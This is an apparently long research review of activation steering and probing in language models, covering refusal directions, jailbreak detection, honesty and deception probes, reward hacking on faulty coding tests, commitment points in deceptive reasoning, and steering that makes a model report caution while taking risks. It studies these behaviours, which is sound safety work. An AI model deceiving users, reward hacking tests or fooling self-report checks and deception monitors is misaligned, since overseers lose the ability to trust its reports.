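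Word overlap isn't the whole story in a fully trained model, though. In an exploratory report, Maruyama and Pace, in *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, followed the open model Olmo 3 7B through its training. Even at the start, when the model had learned almost nothing, harmfulness directions separated harmful from harmless prompts with a score above 0.9, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Rewriting the prompts in different words lowered the early scores to about 0.6–0.8. After training, the scores were high even for the rewritten prompts. (LessWrong's filter for AI-written text also rejected this report, and the rewriting left much of the sentence structure intact.)

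Adding a harm direction to a model's activations can also change the reasons it gives for refusing. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) built such a direction from harmful and normal prompts and added it to Gemma 2 9B's activations when the model was asked about itself, such as what its hidden instructions were. The model still refused, but its use of words about unsafe content rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. It may have treated the questions as dangerous, or it may only have used the vocabulary associated with dangerous questions.

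### Is there a general concept of abuse?

The users in the Haiku experiment have bad intentions, but they are candid with the model about them. Someone acting in bad faith toward the model would hide the purpose, for instance by presenting a harmful request as research. The experiment doesn't test whether Haiku represents that kind of deceit. (The wrong answers mislead the user as well, but steering a model's own dishonesty is a different problem.)

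Disguised requests are closer to bad faith. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the harmfulness representation and tested it on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. On jailbreaks that used persuasion, it was 75% accurate in Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. Qwen2 therefore often represents a request as harmful even when the user disguises it. But this is a representation of harm, and the model may not represent the user's attempt at manipulation at all.

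The other half of Haiku's mechanism, the "refuse and redirect" feature, applies to more than abuse. Goel and colleagues looked for other features that pair negatively with it and found one for users listing medical symptoms. Haiku usually declines to diagnose these users and sends them to a doctor. A similar pattern appeared when a user asked for a fake invoice and the model offered a template for a real one. Users who list symptoms have done nothing wrong, so the refusal feature seems to concern how the model should respond rather than what kind of person is asking.

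Haiku does seem to have a general representation of harmful requests. According to Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), the model forms one during finetuning by combining features for specific harms that it learned earlier. This fits another result from the multiple-choice experiment, in which the base model answered all 129 questions correctly despite the harmful statements. Finetuning must have produced the behaviour, although it could have done so by using existing features in a new way.

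Olmo 3's representation of harm is less unified. Maruyama and Pace compared directions for seven categories, including violence, financial crime and privacy violations, and found that they were related but distinct. The privacy direction was the least similar to the others. A user who stalks someone online and one who plans a robbery are both abusing the model's help, but steering along the direction for one kind of harm may not have much effect on how the model responds to the other.

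Models may also differ in how much of their moral knowledge affects refusal. Reblitz-Richardson took pairs of similar requests, such as embezzling an employer's funds and managing them honestly, and copied parts of the activations from one request to the other. In Olmo 3, copying only the directions associated with moral content reproduced 24% of the full copy's effect on refusal and 66% of its effect on moral judgement. In Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 85% and 79%. Refusal in Olmo seems to depend mainly on a narrow signal of harm, while refusal in Llama draws on moral content more broadly. The Olmo comparison used only 42 pairs, and the uncertainty range for the gap between refusal and judgement included zero.

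Refusal has more than one form. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, could control refusals of harmful requests with a single direction in small Llama and Qwen models. When the prompt told the model to refuse everything, including a question about nuclear fusion, even five directions together did not control refusal reliably. The two kinds of refusal can have the same wording, but only the first depends on the request being harmful.

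## Is a good-faith direction the same as an honesty direction?

A good-faith direction and an honesty direction would probably overlap but are unlikely to be the same. A poker player who bluffs makes false claims in good faith, because everyone at the table has agreed to a game that allows bluffing. The woman who resold the painting and showed the buyer her receipt said only true things but acted in bad faith. Chojnacki's experiment doesn't show how the good-faith feature in Llama 3 8B relates to honesty, because it measured only a choice between two projects, which doesn't require saying anything true or false.

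### What would show that they match?

The simplest test is to build an honesty direction in the same model at the same layer and compute its cosine similarity with the good-faith direction. With 4,096 dimensions, the cosine of two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or about 0.016. A cosine of 0.1 would therefore be unlikely to arise by chance, but the directions would still be very different, because moving an activation one unit along either of them would move it only a tenth of a unit along the other.

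If the directions match, the good-faith direction should also separate honest answers from dishonest ones, and the honesty direction should also separate fair dealing from unfair dealing. The good-faith feature is so rarely active that its strength would usually be zero for honest and dishonest answers alike. It would be better to use the dot product of each activation with the feature's direction, which is rarely exactly zero.

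If the two directions are the same, adding either one should also change the behaviour associated with the other. Adding the honesty direction should make the model more cooperative in the investment game, even after the colours are swapped, and adding the good-faith feature should make the model more willing to admit an awkward fact. These results alone would be weak evidence that the directions are the same, because the calm and confident directions also changed how often a model cheated.

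Chojnacki reports none of these tests for the good-faith feature. The most closely studied honesty directions come from larger models and can't be compared with it directly, because each model has its own activation space. Someone would have to build an honesty direction in Llama 3 8B, preferably at layer 25. The methods are public.

### Building an honesty direction

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) built honesty directions for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6-27B. Each of their 50 training scenarios gives the model a role and a failure from an earlier session, such as missing a security hole in a code review. The affected user then asks about the failure. The model answers twice, under prompts that differ only in their final instruction, which is either to report truthfully or to deflect.

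The researchers averaged the activations over each answer and trained a probe to tell honest answers from dishonest ones. The probe's vector, scaled to length 1, is the honesty direction v. In Llama, v points in almost the same direction as the difference-of-means vector, with an average cosine similarity of 0.94 across layers.

The probe also supplies a threshold, which makes it possible to steer selectively. Let ρ = x·v be how far a token's activation x extends along the honesty direction, and let m be the value of ρ at which the probe switches from "dishonest" to "honest". Ordinary steering changes every token by the same amount. The two selective methods leave a token alone if ρ is at least m, and otherwise apply one of these changes:

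- target: x′ = x + (s − ρ)·v
- mirror: x′ = x + 2α(m − ρ)·v

The target method moves every token below the threshold to the same value s. The more dishonest a token looks, the further the mirror method moves it. If m is 0 and ρ is −2, setting α = 1 moves the token to its mirror image at +2.

These methods are selective about which tokens they change, but the changes can be large. Herbster and colleagues used α = 4 for the mirror method in Llama, which would move the token in this example to +14. For the target method, they set s at 36 standard deviations above the average for honest answers. (That is less extreme than it sounds, because averages over whole answers vary less than single tokens do.)

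The table gives the main results for Llama.

| Measure | No steering | Target | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty score when told to deflect (0–100) | 24 | 77 | 62 |
| Honest answers on MASK | 53.6% | 81.2% | 75.5% |
| Crew's win rate in *Among Us* | 49% | 95% | 80% |
| Honest answers on MASK after harmful fine-tuning | 46.2% | 79.4% | 74.6% |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 82.2% | 65.8% | 78.9% |

The MASK benchmark tests whether a model will contradict its own stated beliefs when a prompt pressures it to lie. The target method cut the rate of dishonest answers on MASK by about 60%. Herbster and colleagues report that steering cut it by only about 15% in a 2025 evaluation by Rowan Wang and colleagues at Anthropic, and they attribute much of the gap to better training scenarios and a careful choice of layer. The gains on MASK carried over to Qwen, but in the researchers' own scenarios the selective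 methods worked less well on Qwen, raising the honesty score from 31 to 66 with one method and 54 with the other.

In the social deduction game *Among Us*, two impostors lie to the rest of the crew to avoid being found out. Herbster and colleagues steered only the impostors and attribute the crew's extra wins to honesty, arguing that the selective methods do not measurably reduce the model's abilities. But the target method lowered Llama's MMLU score by 16 points, so some of the rise in the crew's win rate to 95% could come from impostors playing worse. The mirror method lowered the score by only about 3 points, so the crew's 80% win rate with that method is better evidence for the honesty explanation.

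Honesty and good faith also differ in *Among Us*. Everyone who plays knows that the impostors will lie, so their lies are no more in bad faith than a bluff in poker. We therefore have no obvious reason to expect that steering with a direction that represented good faith would make an impostor confess.

Honesty steering made the fine-tuned model more honest than the original model but not as well behaved, so honesty is not the same as good conduct in general. Training on risky financial data had made about 41% of its answers to unrelated questions misaligned, meaning that they went against human values. Honesty steering raised its MASK score well above the original model's 56.3%, but 21% to 24% of its answers were still misaligned.

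### Honesty, or ignoring an order to lie?

The two prompts in each training scenario differ only in their closing instruction, so the topic and the role can't explain the difference between the answers. But the resulting direction will include whatever changes inside the model when someone tells it to deflect. Glover points out in *Caught and Corrected* that a direction built from instructed deception may represent obedience to the word "lie". If so, a detector based on it could miss a model that lies without being told to, and steering with it might only make the model ignore an instruction to lie.

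One of Herbster and colleagues' results fits this explanation. Steering only the answer tokens raised Llama's honesty score from 24 to between 38 and 42, while steering the prompt as well raised it to between 62 and 77. Depending on the method, half to three quarters of the improvement therefore came from changing how the model processed the prompt, which included the instruction to deflect. Herbster and colleagues suggest that steering weakens the prompt's influence before the answer begins.

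Ignoring an order to lie can't explain all of the results, though, because steering also helped with models whose prompts didn't tell them to lie. The models in AuditBench, another benchmark, are fine-tuned to hide a habit, and an AI agent tries to find out what it is. The agent succeeded 42% to 44% of the time without steering and 83% to 91% of the time with the selective methods.

Glover avoided the problem by leaving instructions to lie out of the training scenarios. In 48 scenarios, a model is given an inconvenient fact, such as a defect in a product it is selling or a failure of its own, and someone asks about it directly. Llama 3.3 70B and three sizes of Gemma 3 often hid the truth. Another language model graded about 6,900 answers, and Glover subtracted the average activation for honest answers from the average for deceptive ones.

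The direction correctly ranks an honest and a deceptive answer to the same scenario 84% to 97% of the time, depending on the model. Answer length alone ranks them correctly only 58% to 68% of the time.

In the steering test, Glover also told the models to hide the problem, and they answered honestly at most 7% of the time. Steering away from deception raised this to 77–99%, while adding a request for honesty to the prompt raised it to at most 11%. This shows that a direction built without any instruction to lie can overcome such an instruction.

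Glover's direction represents something narrower than honesty. It is almost identical (cosine of at least 0.98) to a direction built only from grades for concealment. In one printed example, a battery loses about 40% of its capacity in six months, and the steered model tells the customer that it "degrades completely" and is "unfixable". The grader gave this answer a perfect score for honesty. The answer serves the customer better than the unsteered one, which praised the battery's long life, but it is still inaccurate. Steering seems to have made the model admit the fault without making it describe the fault accurately.

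Good faith doesn't always require disclosure either. A lawyer who keeps a client's secret is concealing something, but usually has a duty to. A direction that pushes a model to disclose bad news would help an agent report its own mistakes, but it could also make the agent worse at keeping confidences.

### Lying on instruction and lying by choice

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) directly compares both kinds of deception in one model, Llama 3.1 70B. The instructed prompts tell the model to fabricate or omit something. The spontaneous prompts only supply a motive. In one of them, the model compiles safety logs for a factory, and reporting a worker's injury will bring heavy fines and a stop-work order. The study applies all three tests, so it shows what a comparison with the good-faith feature could look like.

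The directions for instructed and spontaneous deception partly match. At layer 35, with activations taken from the answer, their cosine is 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.011 expected by chance. At a cosine of 0.5, only a quarter of each direction's squared length lies along the other, so most of what separates honest from deceptive answers in one setting is specific to that setting.

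Probes trained on spontaneous deception transfer better to instructed deception than the reverse. A probe trained on spontaneous deception classified 98% of the instructed cases correctly. The best probe trained on instructed deception classified 89% of the spontaneous cases correctly, compared with 93% for a probe trained on spontaneous cases. When the task also included identifying the kind of deception, probes trained on instructed cases correctly identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions.

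To steer the model, Luikham subtracted each direction from the activations at layers 19 to 32, then had GPT-4.1 Mini score the answers for deception from 0 to 100.

| Prompt | Deception | No steering | Instructed direction | Spontaneous direction | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motive only | omission | 50 | 17 | 14 | 45–60 |
| Told to deceive | omission | 80 | 14 | 40 | 79–81 |
| Told to deceive | fabrication | 91 | 7 | 38 | 83–92 |

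The directions built from instructed lies and from spontaneous deception each reduce the other kind of deception far more than random directions do. The instructed direction is stronger overall, and it works almost as well as the spontaneous one even when nobody has told the model to lie. This is evidence that the instructed direction does more than cancel instructions.

The directions in this table come from the last token of the prompt. At layer 35, the instructed and spontaneous directions are nearly perpendicular, with cosines of 0.05 for fabrication and 0.01 for omission. They may be closer together in the layers that Luikham steered, which end just before layer 35. Even so, the result is a reason not to rely on one test, because very different directions may still change the same behaviour.

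Probes at the last prompt token also failed to detect spontaneous deception, with 53% accuracy, and Glover's probe did no better at that token. Both studies found clear signs of deception only in the answer.

Glover and Luikham got different results when they used a direction built from spontaneous deception to overcome an order to lie. Glover's direction usually succeeded, while Luikham's left considerable deception. When Luikham built the direction from the answer's tokens, as Glover did, the score for instructed omission rose from 80 to 95 and the answers became much less coherent. The choice of layers might explain the difference. Glover steered at a single layer, after finding that only three to nine layers in each model worked, while Luikham steered 14 layers at once.

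Luikham also shows why comparing against random directions matters. In the spontaneous scenarios where the model had fabricated something, subtracting the instructed direction made 97% of the answers honest, subtracting the spontaneous direction made 86% honest, and subtracting random directions made 35% honest. Evidently, almost any disturbance, or perhaps just sampling a new answer, would remove a large share of these lies. Without the random directions, one might have attributed the whole change to honesty.

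### Intent, or text that sounds deceptive?

Probes for deception would be a good standard for checking the good-faith feature if they detected the intent to deceive. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested two existing probes for Llama 3.3 70B on answers that were not meant to fool anyone. In one test, the model plays an actor in rehearsal and recites a student's excuse, "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week." In others, it is openly sarcastic or plays a game called "Wrong Answers Only".

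Both probes flagged 87% to 100% of the answers in these three tests as deceptive. They did much better when the model translated or paraphrased someone else's lie, flagging fewer than 36% of the answers.

The printed examples suggest a possible reason why reciting a lie scored as so much more deceptive than translating one. The actor's answer contains only the lie, while the translator and the paraphraser add comments about their own work. Gupta and colleagues averaged the probe's score over the whole answer, so these honest comments may have made the translator's and paraphraser's answers score as less deceptive.

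Both probes are supposed to detect deception, but they could also disagree almost completely. When the model answered as a medieval peasant who believes in evil spirits, the probe trained on role-play flagged 96% of the answers, while the one trained on pairs of instructions flagged 4%.

Natarajan and colleagues interpret such probes more favourably. Their training pairs put the same factual statement after an honest instruction and after a deceptive one, and leave out the last five tokens so the text ends before it is clear whether the statement is true. The subject and structure of the facts accounted for only 2.5% of the variance in the probes' performance, far less than the choice of instructions did, and they found a similar pattern in Llama 3.3 70B. They conclude that the probes capture the intent to deceive rather than the content of the text.

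This conclusion goes further than the evidence because the experiment separates the instructions from the facts but not from intent. The standard prompt tells the model to pretend to be a deceptive person, so a probe that detected the role, or just the word "deceptive", would produce the same pattern.

In one of their own examples, the standard probe's output looks more like a response to a role. The model plays a Boeing spokesperson whose job is to protect the company's reputation, and an airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The model answers truthfully, but the probe flags the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may count the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. On one set of MASK questions, this probe ranked an honest answer and a lie correctly only 37% of the time, which is worse than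 guessing.

Some evidence supports them. They also trained probes on instructions for behaviour that isn't deceptive, such as joking, role-playing and protecting privacy. The scores from these probes clustered separately from those of the deception probes, so the deception probes respond to more than the presence of an unusual instruction.

For now, agreement between the good-faith feature and a deception probe would be weak evidence that the feature concerns honesty, because both could be responding to talk of deceit. A better test would include an actor rehearsing deceptive lines with no intention to deceive.

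### Misleading with the truth

Misleading someone with true statements, as the woman with the receipt did, is called paltering. It is one of the best cases for telling good faith from truthfulness, because a good-faith direction should detect it and a direction that tracked only whether statements are true would not.

Paltering, which means misleading people with technically true statements through framing or emphasis, is hard to study because models may not do it readily. Luikham's prompts define it as a third type of deception, but the final results omit it because too few spontaneous examples turned up.

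Half-truths and outright lies seem to be related in Gemma 2 9B, but not interchangeable. Natarajan and colleagues' probe for partial truths fell into a cluster with those for overt lies, bluffing and concealment. The average correlation within that cluster was only 0.53, compared with 0.85 in another cluster that included evasion, exaggeration and white lies. The probes come from instructions that describe each type of deception, so some of the similarity could reflect the descriptions.

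A feature's label is an even less reliable guide. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) found that SAE features labelled as deception were rarely active when models lied strategically. These features are probably active on text about deception, and a successful lie usually sounds like an ordinary statement of fact. The good-faith feature could similarly be inactive when a model is negotiating in bad faith. Steering can also fail to affect lying. Berg and Lulla's exploitation features did not change the scores on either of their deception scenarios.

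### From cheating at code to lying in stories

Some directions do link different kinds of bad behaviour. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) studied reward hacking, which means scoring well on a test without doing what the test is meant to measure. They gave Qwen3.5-27B programming tasks with faulty tests that it could pass only by cheating, for instance by writing the expected answers into the program. They derived their direction by contrasting reasoning in which the model decides to cheat with reasoning in which it declines.

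They then added the direction while the model wrote short stories in which a character is asked a question and has something to lose by telling the truth. In one, a man's stereo stopped working just after its warranty ended, and he can get a free replacement by claiming that it broke in the post. In another, a job candidate has exaggerated her role in a project on her résumé, and the interviewer asks her about it. The table shows how often the main character lied at the strongest settings, with 20 stories for each of six plots.

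| Story | Away from cheating | No steering | Toward cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 27% | 33% | 56% |
| Broken stereo | 25% | 45% | 90% |
| Exaggerated résumé | 90% | 70% | 80% |

Steering toward cheating clearly increased lying overall. Steering the other way reduced it, but by so little that the change could be due to chance, and the job candidate lied more often whichever way Meek and colleagues steered. A single strong link between cheating and lying should have produced a more consistent pattern.

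The stories also aren't evidence that the model is lying, because it is writing fiction at the user's request, and a novelist who creates a dishonest character isn't deceiving anyone. The J-lens indicates that the direction promotes words such as "disguised", "trick" and "cunning", so it may represent trickery as a theme. Such a direction would make characters more devious, and it might also make cheating on a test seem like a more natural next step.

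Still, this direction was transferred further from its source than the good-faith experiment attempted. It comes from reasoning about computer code, and the stories contain neither code nor tests, so a link between a few particular words and the answer is a less likely explanation than it was for "green" and "blue". Steering with random directions of the same length would help show how much of the extra lying comes from disturbing the model.

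### The moment a model commits

The studies above mostly treat a deceptive answer as a whole. In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) looked for the moment in a model's written reasoning when deception becomes likely. They took the reasoning up to a given sentence, had the model continue it 50 times, and measured the share of continuations in which it deceived someone. They called a sentence a point of commitment if adding it raised this share by more than 30 percentage points.

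They did this in five settings where deception benefits the deceiver but no prompt asks for it. A card player can lie about which cards they have put down, a guide paid for each instruction can lengthen someone's route through a maze, and a seller can hide a car's defects. A financial adviser can recommend the product that pays the adviser the most and is worst for the client, and a job candidate can invent a better offer from another employer.

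Across four open reasoning models, between 16% and 58% of the deceptive cases had such a point, on average a little past the middle of the reasoning. When paid crowdworkers read the reasoning up to just before the sentence at that point, a majority of them expected deception in 26% of cases. After they read the sentence, this rose to 79%.

Merrill and Srivastava intervened on attention heads rather than adding a direction. They selected fewer than 10% of a model's heads in one setting and patched them, replacing their outputs with values from another run. This reduced deceptive commitments in the other settings too. They also found that predictions of these commitments carried over to new settings much better when based on attention patterns than when based on the words in the reasoning.

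This is probably the best evidence here that different forms of bad faith share some mechanisms, because the five settings have little vocabulary in common. The job candidate lies, whereas the financial adviser's self-dealing breaches trust even if every statement about the product is true.

The labels are less reliable than the variety of settings suggests. The maze guide counts as deceptive whenever the recommended move isn't on a shortest route, so a model that has misread the maze gets the same label as one that is lengthening the route to charge more. The card game has the same problem as *Among Us*, since false claims are part of the play. The heads may also matter for reaching any decision, honest or not. If patching them also stopped models from committing to an honest answer, we would learn more from them about how models reach decisions than about bad faith.

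The investment game doesn't allow this kind of analysis, because the model answers with a single word and no reasoning. If Llama wrote out its reasoning first, a researcher could add the good-faith feature before or after the model had settled on a project. If the feature still pushed the model towards " green" after the reasoning had clearly settled on blue, it would probably be acting on the word itself.

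## Does steering change what the model does or only what it says?

Steering can change how a model describes itself without changing its choices, and vice versa. Chojnacki measured only the probability of one answer word, which doesn't reliably predict how the same steering would affect a longer answer or a series of choices.

### The same push on a questionnaire and a gamble

Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, steered four open models toward taking risks. The models came from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Ministral families and had 7 to 8 billion parameters. The study used two gambling tasks from psychology. In one, the player decides how many cards to turn over, knowing that some lose money. In the other, the player decides how far to pump up a balloon that may burst.

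They also gave the models two questionnaires. DOSPERT has direct questions about willingness to do risky things. The BFI-44 measures the "Big Five" personality traits, and they scored the answers against a profile associated with risk-taking. They ran the tasks and the questionnaires in separate sessions so that a model couldn't match its choices to its earlier answers, and they added each vector at the same layers and strength in both.

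The vectors came from nine methods in four families. Each effect was the result at positive steering strength minus the result at negative strength, divided by the standard deviation of the same difference for random directions. An effect counted only if it exceeded about 3.5 of these standard deviations.

| What the vector comes from | Methods | Median effect on choices | Median effect on self-description |
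|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for the task, such as "Flip as many cards as possible" | 2 | 6.2 | 33.4 on DOSPERT, 6.9 on BFI-44 |
| The model's own choices in the task | 2 | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of people who take risks | 3 | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five profiles that never mention risk | 2 | 0.4 | 8.9 |

The five methods based on descriptions of people changed how the models described themselves in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire, but changed their choices in none of the 40 combinations of method, model and task. Making the vectors up to eight times stronger didn't change their choices either. Similarly, the features Berg and Lulla found by searching labels changed only how the model described itself.

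The units measure how far an effect stands out from those of random directions, not how many more cards the model turned over. An effect of 42 clearly stands out, but the change in play could be modest.

Vectors built from the model's own choices worked in all 16 combinations of method, model and task, but they may not represent a willingness to take risks. To build one of them, Kocielnik and colleagues compared card layouts on which the model would turn over many cards with layouts on which it would turn over few. The first group probably contains the safer layouts, so the vector could represent "this layout is safe". A cautious player who believed that would also turn over more cards. Only 7% of the effect carried over to the other task, which would be surprising if the vector represented a general willingness to take risks.

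The split between self-description and choices may not hold for every trait. Sun and Zhang's altruism vector came from answers to everyday dilemmas, yet it changed how much money a model gave away. Nobody has fully compared self-description with choices for honesty. Until someone does, if a vector makes a model call itself trustworthy, that is weak evidence that the model will cheat less.

### More risk, or just a bigger number?

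Only vectors derived from task instructions changed both the model's choices and its self-description. But the instruction "flip as many cards as possible" calls for a large number as well as risk, and the model answers the card task with a number. A vector that made the model give larger numbers would therefore look like one that made it take more risks.

To test this, Kocielnik and colleagues built 12 "shortcut" directions for features such as quantities, task wording, response format and agreement with questionnaire items. They then removed the part of each steering vector that lay along those directions. The task-instruction vectors kept only 32% of their effect on choices, and the remaining effect could not be distinguished from that of random directions at any strength. Most of the loss came from removing the quantity directions. The vectors from the model's own choices kept 74% of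 their effect.

More of the effect on self-description remained in this test, 64% to 66% in the three families that had one, so wording explains only part of it.

The good-faith experiment needs the same treatment. A researcher could build directions for colour words, approval and business vocabulary, subtract them from the good-faith direction and steer with what remains. This would remove more than the direct push on " green" and " blue", although it would not cover every possible shortcut.

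The vectors that changed choices and those that changed self-description were nearly perpendicular. Subtracting from each vector the part it shared with the other group left 92% to 102% of its effect. This rules out one simple explanation of the split, that a single "risk" direction drives both outputs but one more weakly.

In another test, Kocielnik and colleagues deleted directions from the model's activations at every layer and token, rather than from the steering vector. When they deleted the directions of the other families that moved the same output, the effect of the own-choice vectors fell to 40%, and the effects of the two description-based families on self-description fell to 38% and 32%. Vectors that start out different apparently rely on some of the same later processing.

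That shared processing could be an idea of risk or whatever the model needs to answer with a number. Deleting the 12 shortcut directions from the activations during the questionnaires eliminated the steering effect, while deleting the same number of random directions left 99% of it. But deleting the shortcuts also changed the unsteered model's answers, so the deletion may have broken the model's ability to fill in a questionnaire.

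### A model that reports caution and gambles

If the two kinds of vector are nearly independent, one can add them together and choose the sign of each. Kocielnik and colleagues combined a vector B that changes choices with a vector S that changes self-description:

v = (1 − β)·B ± β·S

They rescaled the result to a standard length and varied β from 0.3 to 0.7. With a plus sign, the model's choices and self-description moved in the same direction 91% of the time. With a minus sign, they moved in opposite directions 77% of the time (69% to 89%, depending on the model), so the model reported more caution while taking more risk, or the reverse.

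Someone with access to a reckless model's activations could use this to make it pass a questionnaire. This also weakens a natural argument about honesty. If steering makes a model both describe itself as fair and play fairly, the two changes may not come from one disposition, because a vector with two unrelated parts would give the same result.

### From one letter to a whole answer

The choices in this study are single answers, as in the investment game, and a vector that changes single answers may affect longer text differently. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) built difference-of-means vectors from multiple-choice answers for seven behaviours in four chat models. On new multiple-choice questions, the vectors changed the probability of the target answer by 12 percentage points on average. Random vectors of the same length and vectors built after randomly swapping the answers in the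 training pairs had almost no effect.

Raj then steered the models with the same vectors, at strengths that had looked safe on standard tests, and had them write open-ended answers to 24 prompts for each of three behaviours. GPT-5.6 Sol rated each answer from 0 to 4 for how strongly it showed the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Steered away | No steering | Steered toward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (flattering or agreeing too readily) | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
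| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination (making things up) | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy changed as expected from the multiple-choice results. Steering toward refusal slightly reduced refusal, and steering either toward or away from hallucination increased it, which looks more like disruption than control.

Llama 3.1 8B was still writing after 4,096 tokens on seven of the 24 refusal prompts when steered away from refusal, and on five of the 24 hallucination prompts when steered toward hallucination. A multiple-choice test can't detect this because it only compares the scores of the answer letters.

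Small errors also have more chances to do harm in a long answer. If steering gave each token a 0.5% chance of ruining the text, a one-letter answer would be fine 99.5% of the time, but a 300-token answer would be fine only 0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 22% of the time. Models sometimes recover from a bad word, so this overstates the problem, but it shows why a steering strength that looks harmless on one-letter answers can ruin an essay.

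Harabor, Ye and colleagues steered 16 small models in November 2026 and gave the same warning about multiple-choice benchmarks in *Ghost Hunt*. One of their directions, based on a published method for building a probe, worked no better than random directions.

Chojnacki checked that " green" and " blue" kept nearly all the probability, but like a multiple-choice test, this doesn't show whether the steered Llama can still write coherently. An easy way to test that would be to ask it to explain its choice in a paragraph, or to write to its partner. If its writing were incoherent, the 47% defection rate would mean much less.

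### From one choice to a whole game

Sequences of actions are harder still to predict, because each action changes the situation in which the model chooses the next. The outcome can depend heavily on details that an average leaves out, as an invented example shows.

Two copies of a model play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and each considers only the previous round. Without steering, each copy defects 5% of the time if both cooperated and 95% of the time otherwise. Averaged over the four possible previous rounds, that is 72.5%. Steering then lowers the average to about 54%, and it could do so in at least two ways:

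| Effect of steering | Average defection probability | Rounds in which both cooperate, in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5% | 2.5% |
| Defection falls from 95% to 70% after any round with a defection | 53.75% | 48% |
| Defection falls from 95% to 20%, but only after the model exploited a cooperative partner | 53.75% | 13% |

The average falls by the same amount in both cases, but the first kind of steering produces far more cooperation. It makes both players more forgiving, so they can return to cooperating after a run of mutual defection. Against a partner who always defects, a more forgiving player would just lose money.

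One could do a similar calculation with a memory of three rounds using Chojnacki's 64 probabilities, without running the model again. The result would still be approximate, because the record in the prompt would keep growing in a real game. There is little direct evidence on long sequences, apart from the finding that steered impostors lost more often at *Among Us*.

### Is it better just to ask?

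A prompt such as "bargain fairly" needs no access to the model's activations, and for a long time prompting also seemed to work better than steering. The main evidence was AxBench (Wu et al., 2025), which ranked prompting first and fine-tuning second.

The AxBench score is the harmonic mean of three ratings, for the target concept (c), relevance to the instruction (r) and fluency (f):

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f)

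Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. A method therefore scores poorly if it forces the concept into the text but makes everything else worse, as strong steering tends to do.

The benchmark mostly tests whether a model can work a concept into its answer to an unrelated request, which is very different from changing its conduct. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) notes that the concepts come from SAE features and are often very fine-grained. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) adds that the benchmark's checks for side effects cover only fluency and instruction-following. A model that wrote fluently about good faith while becoming less fair would score well.

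Later methods have narrowed the gap between steering and prompting. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) treated a prompt as a kind of steering and measured how much it changed the activation at each token of the answer. The prompt had a strong effect on some tokens and almost none on others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token. They then trained a small function to set the steering strength for each token from its activation, and this method compared favourably with prompting on AxBench.

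The steering method in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) still does worse than prompting on AxBench, but it does better on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion in all three models tested. Those traits are closer to good faith than the topics in AxBench are, so the AxBench ranking is not a reliable guide to which method would work best for honesty.

#### What ready-made steering cost

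Goodfire's Auto Steer takes a request such as "be funny", finds SAE features that distinguish funny answers from others, and sets their strengths. *Mind the Coherence Gap*, a week-long project from early 2025, compared it with adding the request to the prompt. Auto Steer lowered coherence by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale. One model steered to be more creative began a story about a magical forest with "Ideas ideas magical ideas forest ideas".

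*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, with 14 requests and 171 MMLU questions. The models had to write out their reasoning before choosing an answer, which exposes damage that could be missed if they gave only a letter.

| Model | Measure | No request | Prompt | Auto Steer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Requested behaviour | 2.78 | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.86 |
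| | Coherence | 4.57 | 4.62 | 2.24 | 2.52 |
| | Correct answers | 64% | 66% | 46% | 53% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Requested behaviour | 3.09 | 3.11 | 3.57 | 3.33 |
| | Coherence | 4.95 | 4.95 | 3.89 | 4.41 |
| | Correct answers | 86% | 87% | 73% | 79% |

Sprejer and colleagues conclude that prompting strikes the best balance. But in the 70B model the prompt raised the behaviour score by only 0.02, so the answers stayed coherent partly because the prompt barely changed the behaviour. Auto Steer did change the behaviour, but when it was used to make the 8B model's answers educational, accuracy fell to 24.7%, about what guessing among four options would give.

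The comparison covers one automatic tool, with the strengths that the tool chose. Raj's results suggest that a careful choice of strength avoids some of this damage. They also show the limits of that approach: even at strengths that kept three multiple-choice benchmarks within a 3-point limit, scores on written arithmetic problems fell by about 10 points on average. (Raj used only 64 problems, and most of the individual drops could be due to chance.)

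### Changing things nobody meant to change

Steering can change a model's behavior in ways nobody was looking for, even when the model stays fluent. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) tested five steering methods on three small chat models. They steered the models to suppress refusals, reduce hallucinations or reduce bias, then measured other behaviors on 18 datasets.

Performance on social behaviour, which covers flattery and prolonging conversations unnecessarily, fell the most, by as much as 76%. Suppressing refusals often lowered scores on simple moral questions, in one case by 26%. Steering against hallucination shifted political opinions by up to 25% to the right in one model and 28% to the left in another, although that goal is unrelated to politics.

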